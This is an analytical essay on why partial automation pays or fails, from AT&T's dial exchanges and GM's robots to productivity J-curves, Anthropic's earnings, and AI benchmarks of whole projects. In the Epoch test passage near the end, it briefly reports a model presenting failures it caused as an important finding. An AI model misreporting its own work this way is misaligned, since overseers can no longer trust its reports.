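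Feigenbaum and Gross describe the problem with a simple model. Each of the firm's activities combines a task of its own, such as billing, with switching. Automating either task lowers the activity's cost by α/2, and using the same method for both, whether manual or automatic, lowers it by β. The cost of the activity is then

- 1 − β if people do both tasks,
- 1 − α/2 if a machine does one of them,
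- 1 − α − β if machines do both.

If α is 0.3 and β is 0.2, the activity costs 0.80 when people do everything and 0.50 when machines do. Automating only the switching raises the cost to 0.85, so the firm would not install the switch even if it were free. This happens whenever β is greater than α/2. In this model, a machine can do its own task more cheaply than a person and still be worthless until the firm automates the tasks around it.

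AT&T did not have to replace every operator before automation paid, though nobody has measured β for the company. Dial exchanges handled local calls, while operators still connected long-distance calls, gave out numbers and answered emergency calls. AT&T developed equipment that let manual and automatic exchanges work together. It had to change many parts of local service at once, but it could leave much of the other work to people for decades.

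The switch saved more in larger cities. A network of Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, so 1,000 subscribers have about half a million and 45,000 subscribers have about a billion. Operators in a large city needed more switchboards and more help from one another to complete a call, and the cost of each additional subscriber rose as the network grew. By 1940, 98 percent of the 50 largest cities that Feigenbaum and Gross studied had at least some dial service, but only 7 percent of those below the top 500 did. Small towns had to wait until they grew or the equipment improved.

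AT&T's engineers expected automation to reduce the number of operators needed by 70 to 80 percent. In smaller cities, where the whole town usually switched to dial service at once, the number of operators fell by nearly half, and the companies hired more clerks and mechanics. Nationally, the number of operators in the telephone industry still rose from roughly 140,000 in 1920 to nearly 190,000 in 1930, because the growing network added operator jobs faster than dial service eliminated them.

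Feigenbaum and Gross, in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used census records to follow the telephone operators who lost their jobs. A decade later, these operators were more likely to have lower-paying work or none at all. Younger women entering the labor market were as likely as before to find work, because new clerical and service jobs replaced the lost ones. By 2025 the United States had only 3,500 telephone operators, plus 35,400 people working at switchboards and answering services.

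AT&T's monopoly probably does not explain the delay. Regulators let it charge more when it invested in equipment, which gave it a reason to automate. State-run telephone services also took decades to automate. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, and Australia took from 1912 to 1991.

### General Motors' robots

In 1979, a small Japanese car cost about $1,500 less to make than a similar American one, and many American executives blamed the cost of labor. General Motors (GM) responded by automating. It spent $42 billion between 1980 and 1987 on re-equipping old factories and building seven new ones, according to a course project at the University of Texas. Only some of this money went on robots, so the total overstates the cost of automating.

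According to the University of Texas' *GM's Plants*, the Hamtramck plant in Detroit, which opened in 1985, had 260 robots and 50 driverless vehicles for moving parts. Some robots smashed cars or damaged one another. Others fitted the wrong parts or sprayed paint in the wrong places, and the driverless vehicles often broke down. Computers monitoring the line produced more data than the workers had time to read, so the workers could not correct faults quickly, according to the University of Texas' *Results*.

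Breakdowns compound along an assembly line much as an AI agent's mistakes do over many steps. If 260 robots stood in a single line and each worked 99 percent of the time, all of them would be working at the same time only 7 percent of the time. If each worked 99.9 percent of the time, that figure would rise to 77 percent. Factories limit the damage by keeping spare parts and half-finished cars between stations, but this costs money and takes up space.

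GM also had a plant that did well with much less automation. In Fremont, California, Toyota's managers ran an old GM factory that made cars for both companies. They simplified job descriptions, organized workers into teams and gave them more power to stop the line when they noticed a problem, according to the University of Texas' *Failure Reasons*. The plant's success suggests that GM had misunderstood its rivals' advantage. Much of that advantage came from how they organized work, which GM could not match by replacing workers with robots.

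GM made few such changes itself. CNNMoney's *GM and me* (2008) reports that an internal review found the company still making decisions under much the same structure as 50 years earlier. GM also automated too fast for its staff to master the machines. Ford and Chrysler, which were close to bankruptcy in the early 1980s, could not afford to automate as quickly, and the University of Texas' *Ford's Approach* argues that going slower helped them. In late 1986, GM was delaying, shrinking or canceling several projects, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *GM's downshifts big plans for high-tech wonders in its plants*.

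*Why Smart Executives Fail*, from the Tuck School of Business, reports that GM's market share fell from 48 to 36 percent under Roger Smith, the chairman who led the automation drive. Robots cannot explain all of the decline, since customers also complained about the design and quality of GM's cars. Carmakers everywhere later used robots for welding and painting, while people did most of the final assembly. Partial automation could therefore pay in a car factory, but GM had bought large numbers of immature machines before it knew how to run them.

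### Why some partial machines paid

The four cases differ in how easily a firm could separate the automated work from the rest, how customers responded, and how much the firm had to reorganize.

| Machine | Separating the automated work | Demand | Reorganization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power looms | Easy, since weavers stepped in when a loom stopped | Cheaper cloth greatly increased sales | Large where weavers had worked at home, small in Fukui's factories |
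| Cash machines | Easy for cash and simple deposits | Cheaper branches probably encouraged some expansion | Small until customers stopped visiting branches |
| Automatic exchanges | Hard without new telephones, numbers and billing | Grew quickly, although dial service often raised prices | Extensive, over several decades |
| GM's robots | Hard, since one fault could disrupt the rest of the line | GM lost market share | Necessary, but GM did little of it |

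Whether a partial machine pays at first seems to depend most on whether its work can be separated from the work people still do. A weaver with two looms could deal with a stopped one while the other kept running, and a customer whose cash machine was broken could still go to a teller. At Hamtramck, people could not easily take over from a broken robot. AT&T could separate local calls from the operators' other work only after redesigning much of its local service.

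Growing demand helped the workers more than it helped the machine's owner. A mill that sold no extra cloth could still profit by giving each weaver two looms and employing half as many weavers. People who cite tellers or weavers to show that AI will preserve jobs are therefore making a different claim from Christiano's.

The need to reorganize mainly affects how long adoption takes, as it did when factories changed from steam to electric power. Power looms spread through Fukui in less than a decade partly because nearly half of its weavers already worked in factories. But four cases are too few to establish a general rule, especially since GM's machines were also less reliable than the others.

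### The machines nobody remembers

Lists of successful machines exaggerate how often partial automation pays. Suppose inventors start work on 100 machines. Forty are useful when half finished, and all of these reach the market. The other 60 are useless until complete, and the inventors run out of money on 50 of them. A historian who studies the 50 machines that reached the market will find that 80 percent had a useful early version, although only 40 percent of the original 100 did. If Google had stopped funding Waymo in 2019, driverless taxis might have been missing from these lists too.

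The best-known cases are unusual in other ways too. Writers retell the story of bank tellers because it is surprising. Feigenbaum and Gross chose AT&T because it was so slow to automate, and they point out that hybrid corn and antibiotics, which required little reorganization, spread quickly. GM's failure is famous because the company was enormous, while a small manufacturer that wasted its savings on one bad robot would have left hardly any record.

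These case studies show that a machine can earn money long before it does a whole job, but not how often this happens. A fairer test would cover everything that inventors tried to build in some field, including the projects they abandoned, and count how many earned money before they were finished.

### From single-purpose machines to AI

Schickling, an economist at the investment firm Vanguard, compares today's AI to the cash machine. Language models do some tasks and help with many more, and in August 2026 he found no widespread fall in employment in the occupations most exposed to them. He expects larger effects only when companies redesign their work around AI, as banks did around the mobile phone. The comparison is reasonable, but teller employment was stable for about 30 years before it began to fall, so a few years of stable employment are weak evidence of what will happen later.

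People may also keep the remaining tasks for less time with AI than they did with these machines. Making a loom weave faster did not make it better at changing its own bobbin. Looms that could do so did not come into use until 1895, 110 years after Cartwright's patent, so weavers had several generations to benefit from being indispensable. A new version of a language model often improves at many tasks at once, including some that its predecessor left to people. It may also improve at the jobs that displaced workers would move into. Many of the young women who could no longer become telephone operators took clerical jobs instead, and AI can now do much of that work.

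The same generality could make partial automation easier to adopt. AT&T had to change its telephones and numbers because Strowger's switch could not process spoken exchange names. Bell's managers preferred human operators partly for their flexibility. An AI that understood speech could have answered the same calls and written the same billing tickets with far fewer changes elsewhere. In Feigenbaum and Gross's model, this would make β smaller, so automating one task would be more likely to pay. But as GM's experience suggests, flexibility does not help much if the system makes mistakes that nobody catches in time.

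Textile machines came closer than most single-purpose machines to transforming the whole economy as quickly as Christiano expects AI to, though no single-purpose machine could do so. Bessen cites one estimate that textiles provided over half of England's productivity gains between 1760 and 1860, and another that they provided 36 percent of Britain's between 1780 and 1860. People still did essential work in the mills throughout this period. Despite these gains, the British economy never grew by more than a few percent a year for long, because most people worked in industries that the new machines hardly affected.

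## Why can a useful technology take years to pay off?

AT&T gained little from automatic switches until it had supplied new telephones, rewired its exchanges and taught its customers to dial. Economists call this spending complementary investment, which covers the training, data, software and reorganization that a new technology needs before it pays off. Accountants mostly treat it as a running cost. If a firm spends $1 million on a machine, its accounts show a new asset, but if it spends $1 million teaching its staff to use the machine, they usually show only higher costs for that year.

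The problem became famous with computers. In 1987, the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, argue that such a delay is normal for a general-purpose technology, meaning one that spreads to most industries, keeps improving and leads to further inventions. Measured productivity follows a J-shaped path, falling or stalling while firms make the complementary investment and rising once that investment starts to pay off.

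### Five years at one firm

Suppose 100 workers produce $10 million of goods a year. Their firm adopts an AI system, which for simplicity is free, and spends three years adapting to it. During that time, some workers tidy data, rewrite procedures and train their colleagues instead of making goods. Each $1 million of this work adds $400,000 a year to what the firm can produce, starting the following year. The new methods become obsolete at the end of year five.

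| Year | Workers busy with the change | Sales | New methods built | Sales plus new methods | Sales per worker compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | $9.0 million | $1.0 million | $10.0 million | −10% |
| 2 | 20 | $8.4 million | $2.0 million | $10.4 million | −16% |
| 3 | 10 | $10.2 million | $1.0 million | $11.2 million | +2% |
| 4 | 0 | $11.6 million | 0 | $11.6 million | +16% |
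| 5 | 0 | $11.6 million | 0 | $11.6 million | +16% |

In the first two years, official statistics would show the same number of workers producing less. They would understate productivity because they would not count the $3 million of new methods. In the last two years, they would overstate it because they would show the workers producing more without counting the $4 million of earlier investment behind the gain. The extra output is just the return on that investment, so the firm has not become more efficient in the economist's sense.

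The project is still worth doing. The firm gives up $2.6 million of sales in the first two years and gains $3.4 million in the next three, a return of about 10 percent a year. But at the end of year two the project would look like a failure, because the firm would have seen only the losses.

### How much the statistics miss

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors used share prices to estimate the uncounted investment. If investors value a company at more than its buildings, equipment and other recorded assets, the difference may reflect assets that the accounts leave out. In data on American companies since the 1960s, each dollar of recorded research and development was associated with two to three dollars of market value. For computers, they started from an older estimate of about $12 of market value per dollar of equipment and software, but mostly used a more cautious $10.

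Let m be this multiple. For one type of investment, true productivity growth exceeds measured growth by

(m − 1) × investment's share of output × (growth of investment − growth of the capital stock).

If m is 10, software investment is 1 percent of output, and investment grows by 10 percent a year while the stock of software grows by 6 percent, the statistics understate productivity growth by 0.36 percentage points a year. When investment and the stock grow at the same rate, the error disappears because the uncounted new investment offsets the uncounted return on the old. Correcting for research and development therefore made almost no difference, since companies had been investing in it steadily for decades, whereas their spending on software had been accelerating since the 1990s.

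Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) estimate that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official figures, after accounting for the unmeasured investment that accompanied computer hardware and software. The gap is large, but it built up slowly. Even if all of it opened after 1990, productivity grew only about half a percentage point a year faster than the official figures showed.

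The estimate relies on investors valuing companies correctly. Share prices can also be high because a company has little competition or investors are too optimistic. The estimated value of research and development rose and fell with the stock market. Hidden investment doesn't explain why American productivity growth slowed after 2004. In the 2018 draft, measured productivity growth fell from 1.63 percent a year in 1995–2004 to 0.40 percent in 2005–2017. With hidden investment included, it fell from 2.53 to 0.85 percent, a larger drop in percentage points.

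### Factories and the electric motor

The standard precedent is the electrification of factories, which the Stanford economic historian Paul David described in his 1990 paper "The Dynamo and the Computer." As the History News Network retells it, light bulbs were available by 1879 and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient. According to David, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900 and about half around 1920.

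A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners stacked the floors around the engine to keep the shafts short, and all the belts ran at the same speed. Many owners first used electricity by replacing the steam engine with a big electric motor and changing nothing else. This brought almost no measurable gain, according to the blogger Antoine Buteau's summary of David's argument.

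The gains came when each machine got its own small motor. Without heavy overhead shafts, a factory could be a light, single-story building, and managers could arrange the machines in the order the work required. But an owner with a sound steam-era building had good reason to keep using it. If a factory building lasts 40 years and owners switch only when they replace it, only about half of factories will have switched after 20 years, even if every owner agrees the new layout is better.

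Electricity companies sold lighting from the 1880s, decades before most factories had rebuilt around the electric motor. Electricity was therefore a good business long before it did much to raise output, although lighting customers and the factory owners who later redesigned their plants were mostly paying for different things.

### AI in American factories

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence of a J-curve in AI. Brynjolfsson co-wrote it, so it is not a fully independent test of his theory. In 2021, before ChatGPT was released, the researchers worked with the US Census Bureau on a mandatory survey of manufacturing plants. The survey asked about systems that inspect products, predict when machines will break down or forecast sales. A companion article, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and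 colleagues, 2026), reports that 22.8 percent of about 28,500 plants used AI.

Three comparisons all showed losses at first. Among plants of similar size, industry, equipment and management, those that used one standard deviation more AI were 1.33 percent less productive. The researchers also followed about 55,000 firms from 2012 to 2017 and compared each firm with itself over time. In that comparison, the same difference in AI use was associated with a loss of about 2 percent.

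The remaining comparison was meant to rule out the possibility that plants used AI for reasons that also affected their productivity. Plants whose managers had not named a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle used somewhat more AI than plants whose managers had. If AI expertise affects a plant's productivity only through its use of AI, comparing these groups isolates AI's effect. By this method, one standard deviation more AI reduced productivity by about 44 percent and cost a plant around $11 million, as much as an average plant's yearly profit.

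That figure applies only to plants whose use of AI depended on expertise, about 3 percent of the sample. They tended to have less digital data than others and to be away from the firm's headquarters, so they may have been badly prepared. Expertise also changed AI use only slightly, so the estimate would greatly magnify the effect of any other difference between the groups. The researchers found no such difference in two kinds of plant where expertise did not increase AI use, which is reassuring. Still, the losses of 1 to 2 percent are a better guide to the typical plant.

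By 2021, surviving firms that had used AI in 2017 had grown faster than others in sales, employment and output per worker. But this comparison leaves out firms that closed. If ten of 100 equally large adopters closed and the rest grew by 5 percent, the group's total output would fall by 5.5 percent. The researchers also did not know exactly when each firm adopted AI, so they could not tell how long the losses lasted.

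Changes inside the plants are consistent with a disruptive reorganization. Plants that used more AI had more half-finished goods waiting between steps, bought more industrial robots and employed fewer people. McElheran told MIT Sloan that AI "isn't plug-and-play." Productivity losses were largest at plants at least 25 years old, where managers dropped routines that had worked well, such as reviewing performance figures with frontline staff. Dropping these routines accounted for roughly half of the losses at those plants.

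These losses are real drops in output, unlike those in the five-year example, where workers were as productive as ever but were making something the statistics omitted. A plant that gives up a useful routine produces less, and it gets nothing in return unless the new system eventually does the job better. Some of the early losses from AI may therefore be mistakes rather than investments.

### What executives report

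Surveys from 2026 cover newer systems, including language models. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Of these firms, 69 percent used AI, but 89 percent of executives said it had made no difference to sales per employee over the past three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent on average and cut employment by 0.7 percent over the next three years. US executives expected a productivity gain of 2.25 percent.

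Estimates of the share of firms using AI depend on whom researchers ask and how. The share was 18 percent in American government data for December 2025, but 88 percent in a McKinsey survey that year. The 69 percent figure is also a poor measure of how heavily firms use AI. The executives in Yotzov's survey used it themselves for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. If everyone in a firm used it that much and worked twice as fast while doing so, output would rise by less than 4 percent.

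Results from American financial executives were slightly more encouraging. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 734 of them near the end of 2025. Asked directly, they said AI had raised output per worker that year by about 2.1 percent at large firms and 1.7 percent at small ones. But their answers about revenue and employment implied a gain of only about 0.6 percent.

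Baslandze and her colleagues think the gap probably exists because some revenue has yet to arrive and sales figures do not yet show improvements in quality. This is possible, but executives may also notice that a report took less time without noticing that the saved time produced nothing else. The gains were largest in finance and highly skilled services, at over 2 percent. Firms linked the gains mainly to new products and better ways of reaching customers, rather than to lower labor costs.

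The same survey suggests that most firms have not invested enough for a deep J-curve. The median small firm expected to spend $357 per employee on AI in 2026, and the median large firm $258. Most of this went on subscriptions, services and training. If each dollar brings nine dollars of uncounted investment, as Brynjolfsson and his colleagues assumed for software, then $357 would bring about $3,200 per employee, less than 2 percent of what an average American worker produces in a year. Uncounted investment of that size could hide a gain as large as executives say they have seen, but not a much larger one.

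### Slow payoff or weak technology?

A simpler explanation is that AI has added little because it cannot do much. Yotzov and colleagues cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise American productivity by at most 0.66 percent over ten years. They also cite Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs, who expected generative AI to raise output per worker by 1.5 percentage points a year, or about 16 percent over a decade. A year or two of disappointing figures is compatible with either forecast if gains take time to arrive.

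Hidden investment is also too easy an explanation for disappointing figures. In their 2018 draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated that American growth since 2010 had been 0.55 percentage points a year below its earlier pace, a shortfall worth $107 billion in 2017. Companies were then spending $26–39 billion a year on AI, so about three or four dollars of hidden investment for each dollar spent would have covered the shortfall. The economists found this plausible for 2017, though not for earlier years, when AI spending was much smaller. But until hidden investment is measured directly, economists can choose a multiple to fit almost any shortfall.

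Some evidence counts against the idea that the technology is simply weak. In customer support, writing and programming, where using AI requires little reorganization, studies have found large gains soon after people started using it. In the manufacturing study, younger firms lost less or gained, as one would expect if the main difficulty was changing old habits. But Yotzov and colleagues cite research that found almost no effect of chatbots on pay or employment in Danish workplaces up to 2024. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because pay and employment could stay the same even if productivity rose.

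Better evidence would come from following firms from the year they adopted AI, including those that later closed, and recording what they spent on training and reorganization. If the J-curve is right, firms that invested more should do worse at first and better later. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues suggest a related test, which is whether investment in a technology goes with substantial hidden assets. If it does not, the technology is not a general-purpose one, at least for now.

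A later rise in productivity would not by itself show that firms' earlier reorganization caused it, because the AI also keeps improving. A chain of AI steps, for example, may save no time until each step is reliable enough. Researchers could separate the two causes by comparing firms that use the same model but started in different years. Suppose one group reorganized around AI in 2024 and a similar group adopted it in 2027. If the first group gains much more from the 2027 model, its earlier reorganization helped. If both groups make the same large gain, better AI is the reason. If neither gains, the technology is probably weak for that kind of work.

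The executives' forecasts will allow an earlier but cruder check. They expected AI to make their firms about 1.4 percent more productive by the end of 2028. A much smaller gain would make it harder to blame the delay on reorganization, at least for firms that were already using AI when surveyed.

### Early purchases and late output

A delayed payoff does not stop firms from buying partial AI systems early. The firm in the five-year example would start in year one, knowing that its sales would fall, because it expects to earn the money back. But a better system could arrive too soon, as with Aschenbrenner's drop-in worker. If one made the firm's new methods obsolete at the end of year four instead of year five, the firm would lose $800,000 overall. This risk depends largely on whether the investment carries over to the next model. Clean data and written procedures should still be useful, but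 software built around one model's weaknesses may not be.

The delay makes output a poor early measure of whether partial systems are valuable. When a firm pays $100 for an AI subscription and books it as a running cost, the seller's contribution to national output rises by up to $100 and the buyer's falls by $100. Total output grows only once the buyer produces more with the AI. Until then, the purchase shows only that the buyer expects a gain.

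Gradual change can also look abrupt in official statistics. Between years two and four of the example, sales rose by 38 percent, while total production, including the new methods, rose by less than 12 percent. If many firms finished reorganizing at about the same time, measured output could stagnate and then climb steeply, even if the underlying improvement was steady. This matters for Christiano's four-year test, which uses measured output.

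But hidden investment could not mask growth fast enough to pass his test. Suppose world output started at $120 trillion and grew 19 percent a year, while the statistics showed 3 percent. The statistics would miss about $19 trillion in the first year and more than $40 trillion, a quarter of all output, in the second. Firms that spend a few hundred dollars per employee on AI are not making hidden investments on that scale.

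The more serious risk to Christiano's prediction is that the payoff comes too late. If firms need five years to benefit from partial systems and much stronger AI arrives after three, the partial systems may have added little to output by then, even if they were worth buying. AI companies are paid up front, though, so demand can show up in their revenue years before it shows up in output.

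## How much have partial AI systems earned so far?

Anthropic's accounts are the clearest evidence of what partial AI systems earn, because the company had to publish them before selling shares to the public in November 2026. It took in more money in the first three months of 2026 than in all of 2025, and its quarterly sales had more than tripled by the summer. The evidence from people who use AI is more mixed, and the gain to the whole economy is still too small to see easily in official statistics.

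### What the sellers earn

The 2026 figures below come from *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by the research firm Sacra, and the 2025 figures come from Kanchwala's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan*. The first-quarter costs and loss follow from the totals for later periods.

| Period | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
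| All of 2025 | $4.6 billion | $7.3 billion | loss of over $8 billion |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | loss of $1.7 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | profit of $1.0 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | loss of $0.6 billion |

Anthropic's customers paid less than 37 cents for every dollar the company spent on its operations in 2025, and 96 cents in the first nine months of 2026. That spending includes developing new models as well as running existing ones, so customers of today's partial systems are now paying for most of the work on the next ones. In his argument about the half-price project, Christiano assumed that something like this would happen.

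Headlines reported much larger losses. Anthropic's net loss for the nine months was $104 billion, but about $94 billion of this was an accounting charge, mostly on loans that investors could exchange for shares. The right to those shares became more valuable as the company did, and Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss even though it paid nothing out. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash.

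Anthropic returned to an operating loss in the third quarter. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company blamed the loss mainly on computing power it had bought at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts. Anthropic also recorded a $2 billion expense for a program that matches employees' donations. Its revenue growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third.

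Repeat purchases are better evidence of value than first purchases, since anyone may try a new product once. According to Sacra, the customers Anthropic already had a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. More than 11,900 customers who had each spent at least $100,000 over the past year provided 74 percent of revenue. But the five largest customers provided about a quarter of revenue. Also, a company that builds Claude into its own product can keep buying only while its customers or investors keep paying. Anthropic also estimated that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*.

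OpenAI has published less, but CNBC reported that it took in $13.1 billion in 2025 and used up about $8 billion of cash. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that its annual run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had passed $40 billion by August 2026. Anthropic's had passed $47 billion in May, and Sacra estimates that it reached $80 billion by the end of October. Together, these figures suggest that the two companies sell at least $120 billion of AI a year, though they may calculate their run rates differently.

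Their suppliers are spending several times that amount. Early in 2026, Amazon planned about $200 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet $175–185 billion and Meta $115–135 billion. Not all of this is for AI, and some of the AI improves the companies' own advertising and search engines, so the spending isn't directly comparable with sales of AI models. But if the equipment lasts five years, $500 billion of spending in one year has to earn $100 billion a year to recover its cost. After five years of spending at that rate, the equipment would have to earn $500 billion a year.

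Anthropic has made similar commitments. It has promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing, with half of it due before 2031. In the twelve months from October 2026, $69.8 billion is due, slightly more than four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Over the following three and a quarter years, the average is about $116 billion a year. Anthropic could therefore run out of money if its sales stop growing, even if its products are profitable today.

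Investors became more nervous about AI spending in the autumn of 2026. The Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy index, fell 5.5 percent on November 5, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. Reuters attributed the drop to doubts about financing, returns on AI spending and political support for data centers. The main index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.

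Investors still bought Anthropic shares despite the fall. On November 17, the company expected to sell them for $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that it sold them for about $83 and raised a record $81.3 billion. The shares closed at just over $97 on their first day, while American share indexes were at seven-month lows, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). However, share prices are a poor measure of what AI has earned so far, because they mostly reflect guesses about later profits. A chipmaker can lose a quarter of its value when investors expect fewer new data centers, even if paying customers are using all the capacity of existing ones.

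### What users gain

Some of the best evidence on whether paying customers gain from AI comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 support agents as their company gradually gave them a program that suggested replies. The agents resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average. Beginners became faster and better, while the most experienced agents became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little.

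*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (2024), by Kevin Zheyuan Cui, Mert Demirer and colleagues, found that AI also helped programmers. The study covered 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, each of which gave a coding assistant to a randomly chosen group. Developers with the assistant completed 26 percent more tasks, though the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 46 percent. A count of completed tasks also doesn't measure whether the code was harder to maintain.

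METR, by contrast, found in early 2025 that experienced developers took 19 percent longer with AI. It recruited 16 developers, who chose 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers had expected AI to make them 24 percent faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. The sample is small, and people who already know a large program have less to gain from help with it. But the result is a strong reason not to rely on workers' own estimates of the time they save.

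METR repeated the experiment with later tools. By early 2026 it estimated that developers from the original group took 18 percent less time with AI and newly recruited developers took 4 percent less. Both results were also consistent with no effect. Many developers had left out tasks that they did not want to do without AI. If AI helped most on those tasks, the experiment understated the gain. As the tools improve, it becomes harder to find programmers willing to work without them, which may make more useful systems harder to test.

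The benefit also depends on giving AI the right work. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who used it worked 25 percent faster, and graders rated their work about 40 percent better. On a business problem that the researchers chose because GPT-4 would get it wrong, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer. A firm that used AI for both kinds of work could lose much of what it gained from the suitable tasks.

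The evidence for AI's value in scientific research is less reliable. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024) reported the most striking result, that scientists at a large company discovered 44 percent more materials with the help of AI. The following year, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where the author had been a student, said it had no confidence in the data and asked for the paper to be withdrawn.

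Companies report much larger gains than the trials found. According to Sacra, the accounting firm PwC used Claude to cut an insurance underwriting process from ten weeks to ten days. But files may have spent much of those ten weeks waiting on people's desks, so the faster process may have saved few hours of work. Firms also publicize their successes more often than their failures. However, most of the controlled trials used assistants that answered questions or completed lines of code, while the agents that companies buy today can work alone for hours. The trials probably understate what these agents can do, but nobody can tell by how much without newer experiments.

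### Can AI complete whole projects?

When AI saves a worker a quarter of the time on a task, the worker is still doing the job. Several groups have tested whether AI can produce finished work that a client or employer would accept, and found success rates from 2.5 to 83 percent, depending on what they asked for.

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, introduced in September 2025, consists of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work, and the tasks take a person about seven hours on average. Another expert compares the AI's result with a human professional's, without knowing which is which. In the first round, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the professional in 47.6 percent of comparisons. By March 2026, GPT-5.4 had reached 83 percent.

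The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI launched the Remote Labor Index a month after GDPval. It contains 240 projects that freelancers had already sold, in fields such as game design, architecture, video animation and data analysis. Half took the freelancers more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200. An AI agent gets the same description and files as the freelancer. People then judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

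The best agent in the first round succeeded on six of the 240 projects (2.5 percent), and GPT-5 succeeded on 1.7 percent. According to a reader's comment on *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), 45.6 percent of the failures were below professional quality and 35.7 percent were incomplete or badly formed. These results are more than a year old, and models as weak as GPT-5 are no longer a good guide to what the best agents can do.

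Both sets of results can be right. GDPval tasks come with full instructions and mostly require a document, spreadsheet or presentation, which language models are good at producing. Many of the freelance projects needed video, sound or three-dimensional models, and one unusable file could spoil the whole delivery. GDPval also counts a model as successful when its work is as flawed as the human's.

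Epoch AI, the research group behind the GATE model, tested six AI models on 11 tasks from the group's own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch's staff graded the results with the same checklists they would use for an employee, and only a score of 100 percent would mean they could hand the task over to a model. In October 2026, the top two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65 percent.

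The models' mistakes were often failures of judgment. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it let them write so little that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to copy but designed a graph too crowded to read easily. The models did better at coding and data analysis, where the task was clear.

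Epoch tested newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two scored about the same on Epoch's combined index of benchmarks. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, but two Claude models matched an outside contractor at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own work to better work by people.

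An AI can have a high average score and still fail every task, because one serious fault is enough to have work sent back. Mistakes compound across a task's requirements as they do across the steps of a long task. The table shows how often an AI would meet all ten requirements of a task if its mistakes were independent.

| Average share of requirements met | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
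| 82% | 14% |
| 93% | 48% |
| 99% | 90% |

In practice, an AI's mistakes cluster on the hardest requirements, so a model can meet 82 percent of requirements on average and never finish a task. The table still shows why steady improvement could lead to a sudden change in who does the work. An employer can hand over hardly any more tasks when the average rises from 65 to 82 percent, but nearly all of them once it reaches 99 percent.

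Scores on other recent tests also depend heavily on the choice of tasks. In November, SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies chips and AI, released a benchmark of difficult work in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. The best model scored only 12 percent (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, *GDPx*, 2026). In Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, the leading model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scores 75.5 percent on several-hour tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law.

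### Why people buy work that fails the test

More than a billion people use ChatGPT every week, according to Sacra. Most of them ask for an explanation or a draft, not a completed freelance project, and use only the good parts. This may save a user an hour, which a test of finished work would not measure.

Suppose a report would cost an employer $1,000 of a researcher's time. An AI draft costs $20 and meets two thirds of the requirements. The researcher spends $150 worth of time checking it and $450 worth fixing the faults, which are in the most difficult parts. The report now costs $620, so the AI has saved $380 even though it failed the task. Another draft could get the same score but be so muddled that repairing it took $900 worth of time, in which case the researcher would have done better to start from nothing.

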